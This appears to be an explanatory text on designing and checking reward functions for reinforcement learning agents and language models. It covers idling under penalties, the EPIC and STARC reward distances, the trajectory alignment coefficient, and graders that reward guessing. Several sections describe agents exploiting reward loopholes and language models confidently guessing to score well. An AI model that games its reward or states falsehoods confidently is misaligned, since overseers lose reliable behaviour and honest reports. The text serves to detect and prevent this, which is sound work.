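Robotics researchers have seen the same effect with collision penalties. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The arm lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target, and gained 2 for every step within 3 centimetres of it. A collision ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 200 steps. They trained the arm three times with each of four collision penalties.

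With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less often but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 produced similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions.

The reward function doesn't seem to support Pham and colleagues' claim that staying near the start is the optimal strategy under the largest penalty. An arm that quickly reached its target could collect almost 400 points in an episode. Without discounting, attempting a reach would then be worthwhile if fewer than about one in four attempts ended in a collision. Staying still was probably best only for an arm that had not yet learned to move safely. The driving study proposes raising penalties gradually, which addresses this case.

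In August 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues published a more controlled test. In their main task, MysteryPath, an invisible path leads across a grid to a visible goal. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember what it has found. The path changes only between episodes, which last at most 128 steps each.

The agents used six neural network architectures, five with some form of memory and one without, as a control. Each combination of architecture and reward had ten training runs of 20 million steps, all with the same learning algorithm and settings. The basic reward was +1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. A second version added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. A third rewarded the agent with a tenth of that amount for each return to a tile it already knew.

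They also tested the two exploration bonuses mentioned earlier. E3B gives a bonus at every step, based on how much the current observation differs from earlier ones in the episode, whereas NovelD gives one only on first visits. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training.

| Architecture | Goal reward only | With penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD | Pay for revisited tiles |
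|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 0 | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| RetNet | 16 | 0 | 55 | 57 | 7 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 0 | 58 | 59 | 2 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 0 | 31 | 25 | 2 |
| No memory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty reduced success to zero for every architecture. The agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. They still moved unpredictably among these tiles, so measuring the randomness of their actions would not have revealed the problem. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that no penalised agent without a bonus ever reached the goal, so these agents had no experience of success to learn from.

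They argue that the penalty left the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. This is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent that has to find the path will fall several times, so the penalty reduces the return from trying, but only slightly. At the end of training, GatedDeltaNet agents with the E3B bonus fell 7 times per episode and reached the goal in 63% of episodes. Ignoring the bonus and discounting, their return under the penalised reward would be 0.63 − 7/128, or about 0.58, compared with 0 for idling. The reward function clearly favoured trying, and the agents that idled had failed to learn.

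The control is less clear, because an agent without memory reached the goal in only 6% of episodes even when falls carried no penalty. If it fell more than about eight times per episode, the penalties would outweigh its successes, and idling would be its best available policy.

With either bonus, the agents reached the goal within the first few thousand steps, and those with memory recovered to roughly the level that the same bonus produced without the penalty. E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, and NovelD's only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses work by getting the agent moving again, not by outweighing the penalty. The averages don't quite establish this, because NovelD gives most of its bonus on first visits, so the bonus could still exceed the penalty on the few steps where the agent tries something new.

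Rewarding the agent for revisiting tiles had almost as strong an effect as the penalty. An agent that walked back and forth over known tiles could earn at most about 0.1 per episode, far less than the +1 for success. But 0.1 is also the expected reward from a 10% chance of success, and even after full training, agents with memory but without this reward succeeded only 14% to 20% of the time. Early in training, when success was rarer still, going back and forth probably earned more than anything else the agent could do. With E3B, success rates recovered to 55% for RetNet and 62% for GatedDeltaNet.

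The penalty caused no such collapse in a second task, MemoryS13, where the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. The penalty was 1/845 per move. Three of the five architectures with memory scored at or just below chance (50%) with or without the penalty. The other two scored lower with the penalty, falling from 76% to 68% and from 86% to 79%.

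The difference may arise because a guess at the junction in this task is right half the time. Even an agent that remembers nothing earns about 0.5 on average for getting there, and the penalty for a direct walk of 20 moves is only about 0.02. In MysteryPath, an unskilled agent has almost no chance of success and is penalised for every mistake. This explanation is likelier than the one Malegaonkar and colleagues give, which is that the agent has no state in which it can wait without penalty. According to their appendix, one action in this task carries no penalty, so an agent could wait by repeating it.

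More exploration can also reduce success. When agents were already rewarded for progress along the path, adding E3B reduced average success across the five architectures with memory from 49% to 39%. Under the basic reward, more than tripling the E3B bonus reduced success from about 22% to zero in the two architectures that had responded most to it, although this check used one run each and stopped at 5 million steps. The experiments also cover only one on-policy learning algorithm, so they don't show whether an off-policy learner would freeze in the same way.

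### Finding a loophole

Exploration can also lead an agent to discover behaviour the designer does not want. A pilot run may look flawless only because it was too short for the agent to find a loophole in the reward function.

If an agent comes across a loophole with probability u in each episode, the chance that it does so at least once in m episodes is

1 − (1 − u)ᵐ ≈ 1 − e^(−um)

Suppose an agent finds a loophole once in 100,000 episodes on average. A pilot run of 10,000 episodes then has about a 10% chance of revealing the loophole, whereas a run of 300,000 has a 95% chance. In a full training run of 10 million episodes, the agent would find it about 100 times. The designer could therefore approve the reward function after a pilot that revealed no problem and see the fault only in the full run.

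By the same formula, if the loophole has not appeared in m pilot episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/m. A clean pilot of 10,000 episodes therefore rules out only loopholes that the agent would meet more often than about once in 3,300 episodes.

The rate also depends on ε, often steeply. If a loophole requires three particular random moves in a row, and there are four possible moves, the chance of finding it at each opportunity is (ε/4)³, or 1 in 8,000 at ε = 20%, 1 in 64,000 at 10% and 1 in 512,000 at 5%. Halving the exploration rate to stop an agent from idling makes the agent eight times less likely to find such a loophole at each opportunity, so the designer may wrongly conclude that the loophole has been fixed.

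These calculations assume that the rate stays constant, but it rarely does for long. As the policy improves, the agent spends its time in different parts of the environment, so it may reach a loophole near the goal only once it is competent. Exploration bonuses also change the rate, and a more capable agent may find a loophole without any random steps. A single encounter doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the behaviour, because the reward has to be large enough to affect its estimates.

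A designer can therefore use a high exploration rate in pilot runs to search for loopholes, even if the final run will use a lower one. Any unusually high return in a single episode is worth inspecting, because it won't be visible in an average over thousands of episodes.

### Exploration without a reset

In all these examples, the agent can start again after a disaster. Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms on an island-crossing task, and both sent the simulated robot into the water more than 100 times while learning. Each time, the robot broke and a new episode began, whereas a physical robot would have had only one attempt.

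Even a low exploration rate becomes dangerous if the agent acts for long enough. At ε = 1%, an agent beside the drop falls on only 2.5% of its crossings but has a 92% chance of falling at least once in 100. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a general result without this assumption. Their agent acts in a single unending run and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They define the value V of a policy as its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

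V*(history) − V(history) → 0

with probability 1 as time goes on, where V* is the highest value possible from the agent's current position. This is a demanding guarantee in one way and a weak one in another. The agent has to succeed eventually in every computable environment, but an agent in a trap from which nothing can escape counts as optimal.

The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, which rules out action sequences in the true environment whose value approaches the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time forever. Under these conditions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

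The reason is that the agent has to keep trying every course of action. If it permanently gave up on one, it would not be optimal in an environment that matched everything it had seen so far but gave near-maximal rewards for that course of action from then on. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least δ, the chance of avoiding it through n attempts is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 attempts.

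Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or lose every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world nearly always has some means of damaging itself. A larger penalty for destruction does not prevent these outcomes, because the theorem holds for any event and the agent cannot rule out that a dangerous action will turn out well next time.

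The guarantee is arguably too strong, since it covers even environments in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. An agent that could reasonably ignore such environments would need much less exploration, which limits how far the theorem applies to practical systems. But an agent with realistic uncertainty still has to give up some knowledge or take some risk.

Another response is to replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality, which means maximising expected return under the agent's prior beliefs. AIXI, an idealised learning agent, does this, and it can stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely benefit. But an agent's behaviour then depends on its prior. Almost any policy is optimal under some prior, so Bayesian optimality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe or competent.

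An agent may also be able to explore safely if its model of the environment reliably identifies dangerous actions. It could then try only actions whose results are uncertain but very unlikely to be irreversible, much as a person can try an unfamiliar dish without knowing whether it will taste good, while being confident that it isn't poisonous. ε-greedy exploration does not use such a model.

The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary ε-greedy agents, because they are not asymptotically optimal in such general environments. If ε shrinks over time, for instance, they may miss features of the environment that appear more and more rarely. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee for agents that have to learn about danger by experience, but it doesn't show that a particular robot will destroy itself.

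Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a small simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the method depends on a mentor who already knows enough about the dangers to explore safely.

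### Comparing a scripted, an idle and a trained policy

When a trained agent idles, a designer can extend the earlier comparison with one example of the intended behaviour to find out whether the reward or the exploration is at fault:

1. Write a policy by hand that performs the task competently, or record a person doing it.
2. Write an idle policy that waits in the safest available place.
3. Run both, along with the trained policy, and calculate their average returns under the reward function used in training, leaving out any exploration bonus.
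4. Run the competent and idle policies again with random steps at the training rate.

| Result | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The competent policy returns less than idling, even without random steps | Reward function | Change the rewards or penalties |
| The competent policy beats idling without random steps but not with them | Exploration rate | Lower ε, or use an off-policy learner |
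| The competent policy beats idling in both cases, but the trained policy returns less than the competent one | Learning, often too little useful exploration | Add an exploration bonus, or start some episodes near the goal |
| The trained policy returns more than the competent one by doing something unwanted | Reward function | Find and close the loophole |

In the drop task at ε = 10%, the competent policy returns 10 without random steps and −3.4 with them, while idling returns 0 in both cases. So if an on-policy agent waits, the exploration rate is the cause. In MysteryPath, a successful trained agent can stand in for the script. Its return of 0.58 includes whatever randomness its policy has, and idling returns 0, so the penalised agents had failed to explore usefully. The delivery robot with a 20% collision risk belongs in the first row, since an attempt returns −3.8. But if the designer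 would rather keep such a clumsy robot still, the problem is the robot's skill rather than the reward function.

The averages are reliable only with enough episodes. At ε = 5%, crossing the drop has an expected return of 2.9, but each episode returns either 10 or −50, with a standard deviation of about 19. After 100 episodes, the average has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to be confident that crossing beats waiting. After 400 episodes, it is about 1 point.

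The result also depends on how good the script is. If a clumsy script returns less than idling, a better policy might still beat idling, so the designer should try to improve the script before changing the reward. A single script that beats idling is enough to show that idling is not the best available behaviour.

A short training run can then test the diagnosis. The designer trains a new agent to imitate the competent policy, then continues training it with the original reward function and exploration rate. If the agent keeps performing the task, the earlier agent probably idled because it had never found out how to do so. If it drifts back to idling, either the reward function or the random steps make performing the task less rewarding than idling, and repeating the run with a lower ε can help show which.

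## Testing whether a reward function ranks behaviour as people do

Comparing a scripted, an idle and a trained policy covers only three behaviours, and the reward function may score a fourth higher than any of them. In a small task, a designer can compute the policy that earns the most reward and look at what it does before training anything. In a larger task, the designer can collect a varied sample of behaviour, ask people to rank it from best to worst, and measure how closely the reward function's ranking matches theirs.

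### Solving a small task exactly

Value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state s. The estimates usually start at zero, and the algorithm repeatedly applies the Bellman update to every non-terminal state:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The update calculates the value of each action, assuming the current estimates of what follows are correct, and keeps the highest value.

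Suppose Jueng's grid had Gao's unreliable moves, which go the intended way with probability 0.8 and veer to each side with probability 0.1. Take a cell with the goal to its right, a pit below it, and ordinary cells above and to the left, each with a current estimated value of 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, reaching the goal is worth 10, falling into the pit is worth −10, and entering either ordinary cell is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.6.

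| Action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 5.6 − 0.1 × 10 | 7.56 |
| Up | 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 10 | 6.04 |
| Left | 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 5.6 − 0.1 × 10 | 4.04 |
| Down | −0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 10 | −6.44 |

The cell's new estimate is 7.56, and its best action is to move right. If the pit gave +20 instead, moving down would be worth 17.56 and moving right only 10.56. A designer who drew the best action in each cell as an arrow would then see this cell's arrow pointing into the pit.

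Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The algorithm usually stops when no estimate changes by more than a small threshold θ, which leaves an error of at most θγ/(1 − γ). With θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.99, so a designer comparing close alternatives needs a smaller threshold. The main limitation is the number of states, which doubles with every one-time bonus that the state has to record. Ten such bonuses multiply it by 1,024.

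The expected return of the best policy also doesn't show how often that policy fails. For example, at an exploration rate of 5%, crossing the drop has a higher expected return than waiting, but the agent falls on 11.8% of its attempts. Probabilistic model checking calculates such failure rates exactly. The designer states a property, such as "the agent reaches the goal without ever entering a pit", and the model checker computes the probability that a policy satisfies it.

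A model checker can also handle ties between optimal policies. Value iteration produces one optimal policy, but others may have the same expected return, and the reward function then gives no incentive to choose a harmless one. The designer can remove every suboptimal action from the model, then use the checker to compute the highest probability of a fall under any remaining policy.

### Thirty experts and a four-number reward function

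Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used value iteration to check reward functions written by 30 participants, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. The agent can move, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Eating prevents hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. On each step, the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and must then go to the water to drink. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

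The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each state of the agent: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The values [0, 0, 1, 1] express the aim exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from them. In a one-hour session, each participant chose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. Each participant received $40, plus a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

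Booth and colleagues then solved the task twice for each placement of the food and water, once with [0, 0, 1, 1] and once with the participant's reward function and discount factor. They counted a reward function as valid for that placement if both policies kept the agent from being hungry for equally long over 100 test episodes. This check doesn't use the participant's learning algorithm, so a failure indicates a bad incentive rather than poor training.

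Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were valid with the food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were still valid with them in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, and 8 of them failed. Booth and colleagues then reduced the grid to four by four, and 8 of the remaining 18 failed.

One participant's values, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], show how the placement matters. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating. Suppose that it instead walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks back, turning round early if thirst strikes on the way. It stays free of thirst for ten steps on average, which gives roughly these figures:

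| Distance from water to food | Steps walking out | Steps eating | Steps walking back thirsty | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.41 |

Making the trip to the food earns a higher return than staying at the water when the food is 3 steps away, but not when it is 9 steps away. These are the shortest and longest distances on the smaller grid, and the result agrees with what Booth and colleagues found by value iteration. A designer who tested only with the food 3 steps away would have approved the reward function.

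The participants' comments as they worked suggest why such mistakes were common. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned values to match. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting values, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], made it optimal to drink indefinitely. The ranking is defensible, but a modest reward on every step can outweigh a larger one that the agent collects occasionally. Only 30% of participants mentioned this kind of effect.

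### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward function works well only with the algorithm or settings the designer used. They considered the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid for at least the easiest placement. They retrained agents with every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a submission as overfitted if one of the participant's discarded reward functions clearly outperformed it with any of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) had overfitted.

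In the most striking case, a participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one of the algorithms, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave about 0.2.

The 68% figure depends on a generous definition. "Clearly" meant a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 training episodes, an average of 4 steps out of 200 per episode, and doing better with one of the three algorithms was enough. When Booth and colleagues averaged performance over the three algorithms instead, the figure was 11 of 24, or 46%. The 53% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on training runs.

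A larger computational experiment supports the general finding. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how well the agents performed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Rankings at different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. They also compared how four algorithms ranked 107 reward functions written by participants, and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

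Good results from one trained agent are therefore weak evidence that a reward function is sound, yet designers usually rely on this evidence. In the same article's survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, 18 had judged it by watching a trained agent, and only 2 had scored example trajectories.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Scoring example trajectories needs no training and no complete model of the task. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer calculates which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues turns the comparison into a number between −1 and 1. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

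σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

For example, take the delivery robot with its original rewards and no discounting. Scraping a shelf doesn't affect its reward. Suppose the warehouse manager ranks five trajectories as follows.

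| Manager's order | Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivers in 20 moves | 8 |
| 2 | Delivers in 60 moves by a longer route | 4 |
| 3 | Stands still | 0 |
| 4 | Delivers in 20 moves but scrapes a shelf | 8 |
| 5 | Collides on the tenth move | −51 |

Five trajectories make ten pairs. The scraping delivery ties with the clean one, and the reward function wrongly ranks it above both the slow delivery and standing still. The other seven pairs agree, so P = 7, Q = 2, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0:

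σ = (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9) = 0.53

A penalty of 9 for scraping a shelf would lower the fourth return to −1 and raise the score to 1. Any penalty between 8 and 59 would give the same score, because the score depends only on the order of the returns. To narrow the range, the designer can include gambles in the sample, such as a policy that scrapes a shelf on one trip in ten.

The score also gives every pair the same weight. In the driving example, where the reward function ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the score is 0.67. A reward function whose only error was to swap two almost equally good trips would also score 0.67 on a sample of four. The misranked pairs are more informative than the score, so a designer should look at each of them.

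Some changes to the reward function leave the score unchanged, as they should. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect in tasks that never end, and neither does potential-based shaping if the two trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. If they start in different states, shaping adds a different amount to each return and can reverse the order of the returns.

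The sample has to include varied behaviour, since a fault that appears in none of the trajectories cannot affect the score. Muslimani and colleagues collected trajectories from agents trained for different lengths of time, so performance ranged from poor to good. To find how many trajectories are enough, they scored 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty on small samples and on a set of 1,200. The average correlation with the scores from the full set was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. The rankings came from the task's own performance measure rather than from people, so these figures don't reflect the inconsistency of human judgements.

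### Whether the score helps designers

In a user study of the alignment coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but came from the task's performance measure. With only the reward functions and this ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. Adding the alignment coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a diagram of the two rankings as well raised it to 95%. Practitioners also rated the work as less demanding with this extra information.

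The choices were easier than most that a designer faces. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward function were free of hunger for fewer than two steps per episode by the end of training, compared with about 30 to 50 for the better one. The study shows that practitioners struggle to spot even a very bad reward function by reading it, and that the score identifies it. It provides less evidence about reward functions that are nearly right.

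*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which eleven practitioners with advanced degrees had to choose all eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever a participant changed a weight, the program displayed the new return of every trajectory. Six participants also saw the alignment coefficient.

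The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. Participants with the score reported about 30% less workload, but they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

With groups of six and five, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the group of five, which did not have the score, the average success rate and its standard error were both 0.20. A standard error that large is possible only if one reward function succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more of the five had been good, the average would have doubled. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

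The number of comparisons also matters. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter new reward functions for a racing game before training agents on them. Using 400 preferences, the researchers measured how well the score predicted which agents would be preferred after training, and found that it was reliable only above a certain number of preferences. Their main experiments had collected at most 40, in up to four rounds of 10, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little. The 12 trajectories that gave a usable score in Hungry-Thirsty yield 66 pairs, which is more than 40, and racing is a far more complicated task.

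### EPIC: comparing two reward functions directly

A designer who already trusts one reward function can compare a new one against it without asking people to rank anything. A useful measure of the distance between the two must ignore changes that don't affect the agent's incentives. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't do this, because doubling every reward produces a large difference but leaves the incentives unchanged.

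Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number, neither of which can change the best policy in a discounted task that never ends. To remove the shaping, it replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

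C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the designer chooses, and E is the average over them. If m is the average potential, shaping adds these four amounts to the terms on the right, in order:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

They add up to zero, so a reward function has the same standard version with and without shaping.

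EPIC then samples many transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2], which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either reward function by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so differences in scale don't affect the distance.

In one example on a three-by-three grid, two reward functions looked very different but had a distance of 0, since one was a shaped and rescaled version of the other. Another two had the same best policy when every move worked as intended, so agents trained on them would have behaved identically. Their distance was 0.27 because they gave different rewards for slipping off the path, which led to different policies on a slippery floor.

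EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. Ignoring it is safe only if the agent cannot affect the length of the episode. If it can, the designer should represent the end of the episode as an absorbing state with a reward of zero, and include that state in the sample. Adding a constant only to the rewards before the end then changes the EPIC distance.

### What a small distance guarantees

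Suppose that R is the trusted reward function and R̂ the new one. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for R̂, instead of the best policy for R, loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

in expected return under R. D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ the typical size of the rewards, calculated as a root mean square. K measures how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two best policies produce. It is 1 if the sample matches them perfectly, and larger if the sample under-represents some of them.

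The possible loss approaches zero as the distance does. For distances that occur in practice, however, the bound is not very informative. If every reward is +1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, the loss cannot exceed 200, but the bound exceeds 200 once the distance passes 0.125, even with perfect coverage. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 24,576 for Hungry-Thirsty on the smaller grid (64 states and six actions).

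Poor coverage is a practical problem too. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a maze task. It was identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave more reward than the goal did. When they sampled transitions from an agent moving at random, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward function learned from preferences. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.6 for agents trained on the learned reward and −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself. The fault showed up when they sampled from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which gave Mirage a distance of 0.397.

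### STARC: taking the environment into account

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that EPIC counts some differences between reward functions that don't affect how they rank policies, because it ignores how the environment works. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.8. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure gives the same expected reward as a flat 8 for attempting the move, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically. EPIC can still assign them a positive distance.

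STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove this kind of difference as well as shaping and scale. One version works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculate its value Vπ(s) in every state.
2. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, s′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(s′) over the possible next states.
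3. Divide the result by its overall size.
4. Do the same for the other reward function, and measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is zero if and only if the two reward functions put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee than EPIC's. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the trusted and the new reward function. If the new one rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

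J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the task. This covers any two policies, not just the best ones, so it also applies to agents whose training is incomplete. It expresses the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, whereas the size of the rewards in EPIC's bound can grow through shaping that changes nothing. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always means that some change of policy looks acceptable under the new reward function but does substantial harm under the trusted one. It doesn't show that training would make that change.

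Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks with 32 states. The correlation between distance and lost performance was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. With the best combination of settings, a STARC distance reached a correlation of at least 0.873.

The distances are harder to interpret in continuous tasks, where the designer has to estimate them from samples. On a simulated reaching arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a version with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. The order is right, but a designer who had only the first estimate could not have told that the difference was harmless.

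*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and puts almost all reward functions near 0.5. The geometry suggests a higher figure, because two unrelated reward functions in a large task are nearly at right angles after standardisation, which gives half of √2, or 0.71. Halving the 1.38 for the random reward function gives 0.69. A middling score is therefore about what unrelated reward functions get, and doesn't mean that two reward functions half agree.

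### The missing reference

Both distances require a trusted reward function to compare against, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that designers rarely have one except in benchmarks. The distances are still useful when one exists but is slow to learn from or resource-intensive to evaluate. In Hungry-Thirsty, for instance, [0, 0, 1, 1] could serve as the reference for the participants' shaped versions.

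If evaluating the trusted reward takes a lot of resources, the designer can build a substitute that takes fewer and measure its EPIC distance from the original once. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if a new reward function is 0.05 from the substitute and the substitute is 0.02 from the original, the new function is at most 0.07 from the original.

When there is no reference reward function, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods or from different data. If several are close together, they are more likely to be correct. This is weaker evidence than closeness to a reference, because methods with a shared flaw, such as training data that never shows a particular kind of failure, can produce similar reward functions that are all wrong.

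## Checking learned reward models and automatic graders

Value iteration requires a reward function and a set of outcomes that the designer can write down, and much of language model training provides neither. The reward often comes from a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer) or a grader (an automatic check, such as unit tests or a second language model acting as a judge). The behaviour is text or code, and even a short answer can take too many forms to list.

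A checker therefore has to search for responses that score highly but that a person would reject. Finding none is weak evidence that the reward is sound, because a better search might have found some.

### Guessing and abstaining

A designer can still calculate by hand whether a grader encourages a language model to guess at factual questions, because only three outcomes matter: the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or says that it doesn't know. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is correct, answering has an expected reward of p and abstaining has a reward of 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected reward of 1/365.

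Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. Answering then has an expected reward of

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive when p > k/(1 + k). A designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t can set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

This is the indifference point from the driving examples. A wrong answer corresponds to the crash, abstaining to the parked car, and a correct answer to the safe arrival.

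| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected reward for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this penalty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, although they misprint its value at t = 0.75 as 2. They argue that language models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with invented details.

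If a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by abstaining when unsure and 64 on average by always guessing. Guessing therefore makes the model look better. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the average score for always guessing drops to −44.

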